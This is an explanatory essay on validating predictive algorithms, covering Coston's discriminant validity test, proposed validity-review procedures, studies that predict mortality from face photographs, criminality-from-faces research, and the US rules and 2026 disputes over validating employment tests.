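A system can pass all these tests and still predict something other than what its developers intended. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a statistical test for this problem. The developer names at least one permissible proxy, a recorded outcome that is a reasonable stand-in for the target. For a law school that wants to admit students who will succeed, first-year grades would qualify. The developer also names an impermissible proxy, something the model should not be predicting, such as race. A model that predicts success may also predict race to some extent, because the two are correlated, so the test checks whether the model predicts the permissible proxy better than the impermissible one.

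The model produces a single score f(x) for each person, which is not a probability of either outcome. Coston therefore converts the score separately for each outcome y, using people set aside for this purpose:

P(y = 1 | f(x)) = 1 / (1 + exp(A·f(x) + B))

This step, called Platt scaling, uses different values of A and B for each outcome. It matters because a score can contain a lot of information about race without resembling a probability of being white.

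Each person then gets a loss for each outcome, which is larger the further the probability was from what happened. The test uses the difference

Δ = loss for the impermissible proxy − loss for the permissible proxy

The null hypothesis is that the average Δ is zero or less, which means the model predicts the impermissible proxy at least as well as the permissible one. The developer has to reject this hypothesis to claim discriminant validity.

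Suppose a clinic's staff worry that their depression screening tool detects chronic pain instead, so they check six patients. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The numbers are invented.

| Patient | Depressed? | Probability of depression | In pain? | Probability of pain | Loss for depression | Loss for pain | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
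| 1 | No | 0.10 | No | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.09 | +0.08 |
| 2 | No | 0.20 | Yes | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.44 | +0.40 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.40 | No | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.14 | −0.22 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.60 | No | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.18 | +0.02 |
| 5 | Yes | 0.80 | No | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.22 | +0.18 |
| 6 | Yes | 0.90 | Yes | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.24 | +0.23 |

The tool predicted depression better for five of the six patients. Coston uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by absolute size and adds up the ranks of the positive and negative ones separately. The only negative difference ranks fourth, so the totals are 17 and 4. If each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative, 7 of the 64 possible patterns of signs would favour the tool at least this much. The p-value is 7/64, or about 0.11, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the clinic cannot reject the null hypothesis.

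This does not show that the tool detects pain. If 24 patients showed the same pattern in the same proportions, the p-value would be about 0.004 and the tool would pass. Coston designed the test so that a model that does not discriminate will rarely pass, but a good model can fail to pass if the sample is small. Coston therefore calls a failure to reject inconclusive and recommends collecting more data first.

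With several permissible proxies, the test instead ranks all the losses for each person. If the model predicted three permissible proxies and one impermissible proxy equally well, the impermissible proxy would have an average rank of 2.5.

### Law students and defendants

Coston tried the test on American law school data. A simple model used admission test scores and college grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. Its scores correlated at 0.22 with those grades but at 0.39 with race, recorded only as white or non-white. The permissible proxies were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. When gender was compared with these three, it was the worst-predicted outcome for 46% of students and the best-predicted for only 2%, so the test supported discriminant validity with respect to gender. The test did not support it with respect to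 race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of students, with a p-value close to 1.

Coston also tested a model trained to hide race. It did not pass either, even though its scores correlated at only 0.10 with race and 0.16 with first-year grades. Both models would have passed without the separate conversion of scores for each outcome.

The result for race is weaker evidence than it looks, because 93% of the students were white. A model could give every student a 93% probability of being white, without using any information about them, and have an average squared loss of only 0.065. For an outcome that splits students in half, such as above-median grades, giving everyone a 50% probability produces a loss of 0.25. Converting the scores does not remove this difference. In Coston's own check with family income, the scores were almost unrelated to whether a student came from the top income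 bracket (an AUC of 0.54), but the loss was lower for income than for grades in 92% of cases, because about 92% of students were not in that bracket. Race is still a concern, because the first model had an AUC of 0.89 for race and only 0.63 for first-year grades, and guessing the more common answer does not raise AUC.

The same weakness can let a worthless model pass. Suppose 1% of the people on a watch list later commit violence, half of them are women, and a model assigns scores at random. Converting the scores to probabilities gives everyone a 1% probability of violence and a 50% probability of being a woman. For 99 people in 100, the loss is 0.0001 for violence and 0.25 for gender, so the model passes. A developer can guard against this by checking how much the scores reduce each loss compared with giving everyone the average probability.

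Coston's second example is COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use, with new arrests within two years as the permissible proxy. The test did not support the claim that the score predicts rearrest better than it predicts being under 25 (p close to 1). When the test compared rearrest with race, the p-value was 0.0255. With two comparisons, the smaller p-value had to be 0.025 or less, so COMPAS narrowly failed. A supplementary table in the same paper lists the race comparison as a pass, so that result is unsettled.

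Even a clear pass would have shown little, as Coston acknowledges, because arrests are a poor record of offending. The data also left out defendants who stayed in jail, although courts use the score in decisions about them too.

### Passing every test

Suppose a developer photographs former prisoners and their neighbours in the same booth with the same camera. The developer's program gives the same scores a week later, does well on sealed data and on twins, and predicts convictions better than it predicts age, race or gender. It could still be detecting the effects of imprisonment, such as damaged teeth or a wary expression, rather than a criminal disposition.

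To exclude that explanation, the developer would have to photograph thousands of teenagers and wait twenty years to see who offended. Even then, the program might be detecting poverty, or a kind of face that judges distrust. Each test, like the multitrait-multimethod table, can exclude only a rival explanation that someone has thought of and recorded data about. A case for the construct also needs a theory of why the construct should affect the score.

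Developers can also defeat the tests by repeating them, because a team that tests enough useless models will probably see one pass by chance. Coston uses Holm's correction, which makes the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows. With twenty models and an overall threshold of 0.05, the smallest p-value would have to be no more than 0.0025 for any model to pass. The correction works only if the team counts every model, so Coston wants any fallback models listed before testing starts.

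No correction can make a test informative if the team adjusts the system to pass it. For example, a team can train a résumé scorer on PDF and plain-text versions until the scores agree, without making them more accurate. It can also choose to test for an impermissible proxy that the model obviously doesn't predict, such as left-handedness. Coston warns against changing models, inputs or proxies until the desired result appears, and recommends that a team whose model keeps failing reconsider what it is trying to predict. If the team changes the model instead, it needs new test data, because the old results influenced the new version.

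## What should a validity review ask, and how would it decide real cases?

A validity review examines whether the evidence supports what people take a system's output to mean and how they use it. The review can start while the project is still a one-page proposal, and some projects should end at that stage. Tests on a finished system come after a team has spent its money and may have promised results. Researchers have suggested several review procedures, which differ in who answers the questions and what happens after a bad answer.

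### Four proposals

Many organisations already use ethics checklists to check whether a team has completed every step before release. Coston and colleagues object that these checklists assume the model will be released, a framing they call "deploy by default". In 2022 they sketched a protocol for deciding whether a model is appropriate in the setting at all. It uses open questions because yes-or-no questions discourage discussion.

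Its most useful device is an imaginary oracle that can answer any question about the future. The team first writes down what it would ask the oracle. Staff at a child-welfare hotline might ask whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The team then lists the outcomes in its records and explains how each differs from the oracle's answer. One is a second report to the hotline, but people can report a family again when the child has come to no harm, and they do so more often when the family is poor or not white. Another is removal of the child from home, which appears in the records only if staff investigated. The team that trained a depression model only on diagnosed cases knew about a similar gap, and with this exercise it would have written that gap down before starting work.

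Developers cannot answer all such questions alone. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Recentering Validity Considerations through Early-Stage Deliberations Around AI and Policy Design*, note that hotline staff look for immediate danger when deciding whether to investigate, while the usual tool predicts whether a child will eventually live outside the home. Whether the tool's notion of risk is acceptable depends on the law and the agency's rules, which people often discuss only after the tool exists. Kawakami and colleagues want policymakers, frontline workers, community members and developers to meet at the start, when the agency can still change the tool, the policy or both. They leave open how to give the less powerful participants real influence.

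*Against Predictive Optimization* (2022), by Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, is more hostile to prediction. It concerns systems that predict a person's future and decide about the person on that basis, and it raises seven objections:

- Accurate predictions may not lead to good decisions.
- The recorded target differs from what people care about.
- The training data seldom match the setting of use.
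- Social outcomes are hard to predict by any method.
- Technical adjustments cannot repair unequal performance between groups.
- People have little chance to contest the result.
- People change their behaviour to get a better score.

Wang and her co-authors put the burden of proof on the developer. They found that their objections applied to all eight real systems they examined. The objections are therefore a strong warning about the whole class of systems, but they don't help much in choosing between two proposals. They are most useful for problems that remain when the target is valid.

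The Validity Case of Mukundan and colleagues adds a verdict on whether the evidence supports each claim an institution wants to rely on, including claims that appear only on a screen or in what managers tell their staff. The institution sets out the evidence for each claim. The developer supplies evidence of what the system can do, the institution justifies how it uses the system, and an assessor gives the verdict. Where possible, the assessor sets the standard of evidence before any testing. Mukundan and colleagues reject a universal accuracy threshold, and they do not let strong evidence on one point make up for a serious weakness on another. There are four possible findings.

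| Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning or no defensible way to measure it | The institution rewords or withdraws the claim before relying on it |
| The target is meaningful, but the evidence is insufficient | The institution gets better evidence, narrows the use or does not rely on the output |
| The evidence supports a limited use | The institution may make only that use, with enforceable limits and monitoring |
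| The evidence contradicts the interpretation, or an important assumption fails | The institution suspends the use, finds out how far the problem extends and reconsiders past decisions |

To protect the people being scored, the second finding includes the condition that an institution may not treat its own uncertainty as proof of something bad about a person.

None of these papers reports a trial in which an organisation used the procedure to accept or reject a live project. Coston and colleagues offer only an outline of a protocol, and Kawakami and colleagues wrote a short position paper. Wang and her co-authors applied their objections to systems that other people had built. Mukundan and colleagues say that the Validity Case still needs testing, including whether different assessors reach consistent decisions. Support for these procedures therefore rests on argument and on past failures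 that they might have caught.

### Six questions in order

The procedures overlap enough to combine into one list. The order matters because the early questions take little work to answer, and a good answer to a later question cannot make up for a bad answer to an earlier one.

| Question | Answer that stops the project before data collection |
|---|---|
| 1. What is claimed? | Nobody can say what the output means, whom it describes, over what period and for which decision |
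| 2. Does the property exist? | The claim requires a single inner quality, and there is no good reason to think the people it describes share one |
| 3. What do the labels record? | No obtainable record tracks the property, and the developer will not narrow the claim |
| 4. How could the input carry it? | Nobody can describe a plausible route from the property to the input |
| 5. What rival explanation fits? | The planned data could not separate the property from an obvious rival |
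| 6. Does the evidence reach this use? | No feasible study could cover the people and the decision in question |

A reviewer can usually settle the first four questions by reading and consulting experts in the field. The last two mostly require results, including those of the statistical tests described earlier, but a reviewer can recognize a hopeless design from the plan alone. If a developer plans to take every "criminal" photograph from the police and every other photograph from company websites, the reviewer would stop the project at the fifth question, before any photographs are collected.

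A published definition, like the one suggested earlier for extremist posts, is enough to answer the second question. That question is hardest to answer for claims about hidden traits.

A reviewer who demands a complete mechanism in answer to the fourth question will block good work. Coston and colleagues mention that race was an established risk factor for death from COVID-19, although researchers did not fully understand why. Unequal access to healthcare was a plausible link, which is enough for this question. But Lombroso could also describe a route from crime to the face, through atavism, so the developer should have evidence for the route that does not come from the classifier or its training data.

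If a project fails one of these questions, the reviewer rejects only the version proposed. The developer can return with a narrower claim, and the reviewer starts again at the first question.

### Criminality from faces

A developer proposes software that detects criminality in photographs. The claim is clear enough to pass the first question, but it fails the second because there is no good evidence that people legally classed as criminals share an inner quality. This is the first finding in the Validity Case, and the developer must reword or withdraw the claim. The reviewer does not need to see a dataset, and an accuracy of 97% would not change the decision. Coston and colleagues also reject this task at first inspection. They consider failing such an inspection enough to reject a measure, although passing it proves little.

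The developer might return with a revised claim that the software will predict whether a person will be arrested for a violent offence within two years. Such arrests happen and police record them, so the new version passes the second question. It also passes the third, as long as nobody treats being arrested as the same as offending. The developer then has to explain how a photograph could help predict arrest. They could point to visible signs of hardship or of an earlier prison sentence. Those signs could plausibly help, but they could also explain the predictions without any link to character. The proposal would fail the sixth question if the police wanted to use the software to decide whom to stop in the street, because an officer needs to know whether a person is doing something wrong now, and a two-year forecast of arrest does not answer that.

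### Retention and diligence

Mukundan and colleagues work through a less extreme case. An employer has a model that predicts whether employees will stay for a year, and it performed well on past employees. The employer wants to automatically reject applicants with low scores, and managers describe a low score as a sign of poor diligence.

The answer to the first question contains three claims: that the model forecasts retention, that a low score shows a lack of diligence, and that rejecting low scorers will improve recruitment. The reviewer has to decide each one separately.

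Whether someone stays for a year is recorded, so the forecast has a real target, although the employer must still decide how to count dismissals and employees still in their first year. Diligence may well be real too, but the labels do not measure it, since people leave because of night shifts, a better offer or a sick parent, and a lazy employee may stay for years.

A standard formula shows how an unrecorded cause can pass for a personal quality. Let Y be the number of months an employee stays, X₁ the length in years of the employee's longest earlier job, and X₂ the quality of the employee's transport to work, which the employer has not recorded. Suppose that each unit of X₁ adds β₁ months and each unit of X₂ adds β₂ months. If the employer fits a line using X₁ alone, its slope will be

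b₁ = β₁ + β₂ · Cov(X₁, X₂) / Var(X₁)

The last fraction is the average increase in X₂ associated with one more unit of X₁. With invented values of β₁ = 1, β₂ = 4 and 0.5 for the fraction, the slope is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The employer sees that each extra year in an earlier job is associated with three more months in this one and attributes all three to the applicant's character, but two of them come from transport. The forecast may still be good, as long as people with long earlier jobs continue to have better transport.

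The sixth question also reveals a limit of the forecast. The employer tested the model on people it had hired under its old process, and the applicants it used to reject may behave differently. Even if the forecast worked for every applicant, that would not show that automatic rejection improves recruitment, because the people who stay longest may not be the best workers.

Mukundan and colleagues would have the assessor require the employer to withdraw the claim about diligence everywhere, including in its recorded reasons for rejections and its guidance to managers. Automatic rejection has to wait for better evidence, such as a supervised trial on new applicants and a comparison with a validated test of the work itself. The employer might still use the narrow forecast to estimate how many replacements it will need next year, since that decides nothing about any one applicant, but this use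 would need its own check.

The word "diligence" can do harm even if the scores stay the same, because it affects what people do next. A firm that knows its night staff are leaving can change the shifts, but it will screen applicants harder if it blames the departures on lazy recruits. The word also affects applicants, who can answer a forecast of early departure by explaining a career break but have no way to disprove a hidden flaw, which Mukundan and colleagues argue nobody should have to do.

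### Mortality risk from patients' faces

Two hospital studies published in the autumn of 2026 found that a photograph of a patient's face helps to predict how soon the patient will die. These studies do well on the first four questions, so a reviewer should not reject them for the same reason as the criminality project. Death within a stated period is a precise claim about a real event, and hospitals record it with very little error. Illness is also well known to change the face. Greek physicians described the look of the gravely ill, now called the Hippocratic face, and doctors still take notice when a patient is pale, gaunt or hollow-eyed.

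The cancer study appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in October. *Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models for Health Recognition Using Face Photographs (FAHR-Face)* (Haugg, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, describes the method. The researchers first trained a network on more than 40 million unlabelled face pictures by hiding parts of each picture and having it fill them in. They then used 34,389 photographs of patients who had received radiotherapy at Harvard-affiliated hospitals, with survival records, to train it to rank the patients by how soon they would die. They tested it on about 3,800 other patients from the same hospitals and on 4,892 patients at a Dutch clinic.

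The network gives each patient a score between 0 and 1. 虎嗅网's *看面相断生死，AI居然真做到了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports the published results. Of the 122 American test patients in the highest-risk group, 64 (52.5%) died within 90 days of the photograph. Of the 975 patients with scores up to 0.1, 20 (2.1%) died. These two groups contain only 29% of the test patients, and the others received less decisive scores. Over the whole test set, the model correctly predicted which of two patients would die first about 72% of the time.

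The emergency study, by researchers at the University of Copenhagen, appeared in *Nature Communications* in November and used 27,660 photographs of emergency patients with a median age of 73. The Chinese commentator 老孙去也 gives an AUC of 0.80 for death within three days and 0.77 for death within 30 days in *AI开始给人“看相”，还能预卜生死* (2026). The researchers compared their model with the early warning score, which staff calculate from breathing, heart rate, blood oxygen, blood pressure and consciousness. The senior author says the model was 34% better at predicting early death, according to *丹麦最新研究：只靠一张面部照片，AI就有望帮患者预测死亡风险* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Among patients staff had rated low risk, the model also picked out a group whose risk of death was more than 13 times as high.

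### Rival explanations for the mortality scores

The simplest alternative explanation is age, since old people look old and die sooner. In the cancer study, Haugg and colleagues largely ruled this out. They controlled for age and still found a clear association between the score and survival. They also used a second tool they had built to estimate how old a face looks. The gap between apparent and actual age correlated with the mortality score at only 0.16 to 0.21, so the score mostly measures something other than looking old for one's age.

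A more serious rival explanation is that the score reflects information the hospital already has. The median score was 0.244 for patients whose cancer had not spread and 0.427 for those whose cancer had, and oncologists don't need a photograph to know whether a cancer has spread. Before any adjustment, each increase of 0.1 in the score went with a 32% higher death rate. After Haugg and colleagues controlled for age, sex, race, cancer site, the aim of the treatment and a few other factors, the figure was 17%. Information in the patient's file therefore accounted for roughly half of the association, and the rest is potentially new.

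The photograph itself could also affect the mortality score. Haugg and colleagues compared pictures of the same people with and without makeup, in different light, and before and after cosmetic surgery, and the tool's age estimates barely changed. They concede that lighting, image quality and expression can still affect accuracy. A reviewer should ask for the same test of the mortality score.

The Dutch results give some reason to ask. The score was still associated with survival there, but each increase of 0.1 went with a death rate only 8.6% higher, even though the researchers controlled for fewer factors. Dutch patients also looked a median of 4.4 years older than they were, compared with 1.1 years for the Americans. They may have been sicker, or the clinic's camera and lighting may have made them look older. A hospital that copied a cutoff from Boston could flag far too many people.

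Women's higher median score, 0.357 against 0.214 for men, also needs an explanation. If the women in the test set did not die sooner, the score is partly tracking sex.

### When staff took the photographs

Emergency staff have to decide within minutes who needs treatment first. The headline summary of *Face-gazing AI outperforms standard means of predicting mortality* (Pearson, 2026) suggests that they could do this by photographing patients with a smartphone. But the Danish hospital took its photographs for another purpose. IT之家 reports that emergency staff sometimes photograph patients to avoid mixing them up. 老孙去也 says that, according to the preprint, staff may have taken some of the pictures up to 30 days after admission.

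Late photographs could make the model look better than it would be for patients who have just arrived. Someone still in hospital on the tenth day is probably quite ill, and the picture may show weight loss, a hospital pillow or an oxygen tube, which means that a nurse or doctor has already noticed the problem. The comparison with the early warning score would also be unfair if staff had calculated that score on arrival and taken the photograph days later. The researchers could test this by repeating the analysis with only the photographs taken before any treatment. If the AUC stayed near 0.80, this objection would no longer apply.

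The same problem has affected other hospital software. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that developers must show that the information behind a model's performance exists when staff need help. They cite an early version of a widely used model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When researchers also removed predictions made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment, the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, apparently because the model had been relying on what staff were already doing. An updated version lost almost no accuracy in a similar check, so a reviewer has to test each system rather than assume it has this flaw.

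Timing also affects which patients the cancer study includes. Raymond Mak, one of its senior authors, hopes the tool will help doctors judge how frail patients are before recommending radiotherapy, surgery or other intensive treatment, according to 澎湃新闻's *仅凭面部照片就能预测癌症患者死亡风险？* (2026). But every patient in the data received radiotherapy. An earlier study by the same group used photographs that clinics routinely take at the start of that treatment, as the American Hospital Association's *Can a Selfie Really Estimate One's Age and Predict Cancer Outcomes?* (2025) describes. The data therefore leave out patients whom doctors had judged too weak for radiotherapy, although the tool is partly meant to help assess such patients. The retention model has the same gap, because the employer tested it only on people it had hired.

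### What the score adds to a doctor's judgement

A doctor at the bedside can also see the patient's face. 老孙去也 asks whether doctors would have recognised the high-risk patients anyway, and reports that independent experts raised the same doubt about the cancer study. Beating the early warning score does not answer that question, because the score leaves out the patient's history, the physical examination and the doctor's overall impression.

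The cancer study's listed control variables do not include a doctor's rating of the patient's general fitness, though they do include whether the treatment aimed to cure, which partly reflects such a judgement. Haugg and colleagues suggest that a photograph could help where formal frailty assessments, such as grip strength or a timed test of standing up and walking, are impractical. These two tests are cheap, so the researchers could give them to a few hundred patients and see whether the photograph still improves the forecast once the results are included.

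Mass General Brigham, the hospital system behind the cancer study, reports that an earlier tool called FaceAge outperformed clinicians at predicting short-term life expectancy in patients receiving palliative radiotherapy, which aims to relieve symptoms. The hospital system has filed provisional patents on two such algorithms, so a reviewer would want independent researchers to repeat the comparison. It also has to involve doctors who have examined the patient and read the file. A good study would have them record an estimate before seeing the score, then check whether adding the score makes their estimates more accurate.

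### From risk of death to treatment

Doctors could not tell from a forecast alone whom to treat, even if it was more accurate than any doctor's. Haugg and colleagues write that the tool could flag patients who are unlikely to tolerate aggressive therapy. But the labels record only when patients died under the care they received, not whether the treatment helped or harmed them. The asthmatics with pneumonia show how badly this can mislead. Of the 122 patients in the highest-risk group, 58 were still alive after 90 days. If their doctors had withheld intensive treatment because of the score, some might have lost the treatment that kept them alive.

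The cancer team calls for prospective trials, which follow patients from the time a hospital starts to use the score. In the most convincing trials, the hospital would randomly choose which doctors see the score, and researchers would compare how long and how well the two groups of patients live. Mukundan and colleagues point out that such a trial tests the combination of the model, the doctors and the way they work. A successful trial at a hospital where specialists check every score would not justify automatic use elsewhere.

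A review can therefore reach different answers for different uses of the same score. Using the Danish model to move patients down the queue would be dangerous on the present evidence, because a wrong low score could delay urgent care. Using it only to add a second look at patients whom staff have rated as low risk is easier to defend, since most mistakes would only take extra time, though possibly a lot of it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 0.2% of unflagged low-risk patients die and that flagged patients have 13 times that risk. Then 2.6% of flagged patients will die, and staff will recheck about 97 survivors for every 3 deaths. A hospital would have to replace the 0.2% with its own figure before deciding whether the second look is worth the work.

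In the terms of the Validity Case, both studies have a meaningful target but insufficient evidence for the uses their supporters propose. The hospitals could keep collecting scores for research, provided that nobody treating the patients sees them. The Danish researchers say the method needs more testing in clinical settings. Other uses may begin before that testing is done. Rice (2026), in *AI analyzes a single photo to predict cancer patients' risk of death*, reports that the public can already try one of the cancer team's tools with a selfie. A worried person at home has no doctor to put the result in context, and data from radiotherapy patients provide little evidence about people without cancer.

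### Two ways for a review to go wrong

A reviewer can block sound work because it resembles physiognomy. A rule against inferring anything about people from their faces would have stopped both mortality studies, as well as research that uses faces to recognise rare genetic syndromes. It would also have stopped a Chinese team's 2020 work on detecting coronary heart disease from photographs of faces, which achieved an AUC of 0.73 according to 虎嗅网. Some of these tools may turn out to be useless, but the rule would have prevented anyone from finding out. This harm is easy to overlook because a patient whose illness went unnoticed will never know that a rejected tool might have caught it. The fourth question offers better protection than a ban on inference from faces, since it separates a disease that visibly alters tissue from a character trait with no known effect on the face.

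The opposite mistake is to approve unsound work because its paperwork is good. A developer of a criminality classifier could submit a large dataset, a fairness audit, stable scores and a page of limitations, all of it accurate. Mukundan and colleagues warn that a completed template provides no assurance by itself, and also warn about limits that exist only in technical documents. An employer could remove the word "diligence" from its submission to the reviewer but leave it on the screen managers see. The reviewer should look at the screen and the staff instructions, and talk to the people who will use them.

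Stricter reviewers approve fewer unsound systems but block more sound ones. Suppose an agency receives 100 proposals, of which 30 are sound. If its reviewers approve 90% of the sound proposals and 20% of the unsound ones, they approve 27 sound and 14 unsound systems, so about a third of the approved systems are unsound. If stricter reviewers approve 60% and 10% instead, they let through only 7 unsound systems but block 12 sound ones rather than 3. Which policy is better depends on how much harm each system could do and whether anyone could undo it. For example, a wrongly rejected job applicant may never learn why, whereas a wrongly flagged emergency patient gets an unnecessary check.

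Reviewers can avoid part of this choice by approving a study without approving the use. Mukundan and colleagues allow controlled evaluations under safeguards while a disputed use remains forbidden. The Danish model could score patients on arrival for six months while staff worked as usual, and researchers could then count the deaths that the model would have flagged and staff had missed. Such a study has little downside when the target is real and the doubt concerns the use. It would be pointless for predicting criminality from faces, because after six months there would still be nothing to compare the scores with.

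An agency could also measure its reviewers' mistakes by mixing old proposals with known outcomes into the new ones, removing the names, and giving each proposal to two reviewers who do not confer. The cost-based model for choosing patients for extra care and the hospital's pneumonia model would be good test cases, because both looked reasonable on paper and predicted their own labels well.

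## Which existing reviews check validity, and what do they miss?

Several existing institutions can stop a bad test or study, but most were created for another purpose, such as preventing racial discrimination or protecting research volunteers. They can therefore miss an invalid target unless it also causes a harm they were created to prevent.

### Rules for employment tests

In 1978 four American federal agencies agreed on common rules for how employers choose staff. They built on court decisions such as *Griggs*, the ruling against intelligence tests unrelated to the job. The EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) cover any procedure that an employer uses as a basis for hiring, promotion or demotion, which would include software that scores photographs. (The EEOC is the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the federal ban on job discrimination.)

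An employer needs a validity study only if its selection process has an adverse impact on a race, sex or ethnic group. The usual threshold is the four-fifths rule, which compares each group's selection rate with four fifths of the highest group's rate. If a company's face-scoring software accepted 100 of 200 male applicants and 90 of 200 female applicants, the women's rate of 45% would be nine tenths of the men's 50%. The agencies would generally see no adverse impact, and the company would not have to validate the software. If the software accepted only 70 of the women, their rate would be seven tenths of the men's, and the company would have to show that the scores are valid, remove the gap or find another legal justification. Software that accepted large numbers of people at random would rarely produce such a gap, so the company would rarely have to validate it.

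When the rules do require evidence, the employer can choose among three kinds:

- Criterion evidence shows that scores predict or correlate with important parts of job performance.
- Content evidence shows that the test samples the work, as a typing test does for a typist.
- Construct evidence shows that the test measures a characteristic, such as conscientiousness, and that this characteristic matters for the job.

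Employers have little reason to choose the third kind, construct evidence. The EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* describe gathering it as "extensive and arduous" because it takes a series of studies, including criterion studies. An employer with a good criterion study can stop there without establishing what its scores measure.

Length of service is one of the outcomes that an employer may use without a full job analysis, if it can show that the outcome matters to the business. The employer in the previous section could therefore validate its retention model as a forecast of who stays, while its managers went on describing low scorers as lazy.

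The standards for criterion studies are nevertheless strict enough to expose many weak products. An employer may not infer a test's validity from its name, its advertising or its seller's credentials, and remains responsible for the evidence even when it buys the test. Test scores must not influence supervisors' ratings of employees, since the ratings would then agree with the scores whether or not the test worked. Researchers who try many tests and report only the few that succeed need a safeguard, such as repeating the result on new people. Evidence that justifies a pass mark may be too weak to justify ranking everyone who passes.

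The statistical threshold is much easier to meet. A relationship generally counts if it is significant at the 0.05 level, with no minimum correlation. In a study of 10,000 employees, a correlation of 0.02 would be significant, although it accounts for only 0.04% of the variation in performance. The agencies reserved the right to look closely at such results when the adverse impact is large.

### Do the 1978 rules still stand?

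The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel now advises the EEOC that these rules violate both the Constitution and Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment (*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, June 9, 2026). The office argues mainly that employers who fear lawsuits over unequal results will start to choose people by race. It gives the example of New Haven, which discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam after white candidates did better than others. The Supreme Court ruled against the city in 2009.

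The Office of Legal Counsel also objects to the paperwork, counting 34 essential items of documentation for a criterion study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study. The EEOC's rules don't require employers to validate a test that has no adverse impact, but the Office replies that an employer must study the test's results to find out whether it has one, and that nearly every practice disadvantages some group.

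The New Haven case does reveal a weakness in the rules, because an employer can satisfy them by evening out its results, which may be cheaper than finding out whether the test works. But the opinion's remedy would require even less evidence. It treats tests as "presumptively job-related" and would hold an employer liable only for irrational or arbitrary practices with no plausible connection to the job. Cronbach and Meehl put the burden of proof on the test, whereas under the opinion's standard a vendor might need only a plausible story about how genes shape both faces and diligence.

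The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind the courts or change the statute. If a plaintiff shows that a practice has a disparate impact, Title VII still requires the employer to prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that advises employers, pointed out in July 2026 that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring such cases. Employers would, however, lose an agreed method of defending themselves. Courts may continue to find the old method persuasive, so the firm advised employers to keep their validation records.

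The EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 withdrawing its interpretation of the Guidelines, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. In early December there was no report of a final rule, so the Guidelines appeared to remain in effect, although the administration had moved away from enforcing them.

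The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has already removed references to the Guidelines from its rules for federal hiring, a change that took effect on July 31, according to the law firm NT Lakis. OPM kept a requirement that hiring procedures be job-related, professionally developed and based on an analysis of the job. That requirement applies whether or not there is a gap between groups, so in this respect it is better suited than the Guidelines to catching an invalid target.

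The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP, 2025), which represents psychologists who design employment tests, urged federal agencies to retain the Guidelines or replace them immediately. It argues that rescinding them would expose employers to lawsuits with less predictable outcomes. SIOP's members earn money from validation, but Ogletree Deakins makes much the same point on behalf of employers. *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (Maurer, 2026) also reports experts' advice not to abandon validation studies.

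In testimony published by the EEOC, a representative of the psychologists' society said that the same professional requirements apply to employment tests whether or not they use AI, and that the society had issued a supplement in 2023 on how to apply them to AI-based assessments.

### Independent test reviewers

Other psychologists review tests without waiting for a complaint. Oscar Buros published the first *Mental Measurements Yearbook* in 1938, and the Buros Center for Testing at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln continues the series. For most tests, two independent specialists examine the manual and technical data, then publish signed reviews that discuss reliability and validity, so a buyer can compare their judgement with the publisher's claims.

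COTAN, a committee of the Dutch Association of Psychologists, rates tests on seven criteria: theoretical basis, materials, manual, norms, reliability, construct validity and criterion validity. It rates each separately as insufficient, sufficient or good, so a test with a clear manual and stable scores can still fail on construct validity. COTAN also marks norms as outdated after 15 years.

These reviews come closer to a validity review than the employment rules do, because reviewers examine the construct even when groups score the same. But neither organisation can ban a test, so their influence depends on buyers who read the reviews, or on public bodies and professional associations that require well-rated tests.

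Existing reviews also depend on access to evidence. Buros reviews only commercially available English-language tests with enough technical documentation to assess. A publisher that has never done a proper study may therefore escape a bad review. Someone would have to notice that the test is missing from the Buros yearbook and treat that as a warning.

AI products are also harder to review than printed questionnaires, which change only when the publisher issues a new edition. A vendor can update a scoring model every month, so a review might describe a version that customers no longer use. Reviewers would need a fixed version to test and a promise from the vendor to resubmit the product after important changes.

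### How two criminality papers failed

Scientific journals can demand evidence before they publish a claim, but peer reviewers do not always notice an invalid target. In January 2020, the *Journal of Big Data* published Hashemi and Hall's peer-reviewed paper on detecting criminals from faces. Hashemi and Hall disclosed that the mugshots and the other photographs came from different collections, which gave reviewers enough information to question the 97% accuracy.

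Hashemi and Hall retracted the paper later that year because they had used human biometric data without the required ethics approval. This breached procedure but had no bearing on whether the classifier worked. If they had obtained approval, they would not have had this reason to retract the same faulty experiment.

The editors could have retracted the paper for its scientific fault instead. The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose advice many journals follow, recommends retraction when a major error makes findings unreliable, as well as when research is unethical. Using photographs from different sources for the two classes is arguably such an error, though Hashemi and Hall might have disputed that. Retracting for the missing approval was quicker and left no room for dispute, but it also left later researchers without an official explanation of the scientific fault.

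A second paper was never published. In May 2020 Harrisburg University announced that two professors and a doctoral student had built software that predicted criminality from a photograph with 80% accuracy. The announcement named Springer Nature as the publisher and suggested that the software could help law enforcement. Critics objected at once, and the university took the announcement down.

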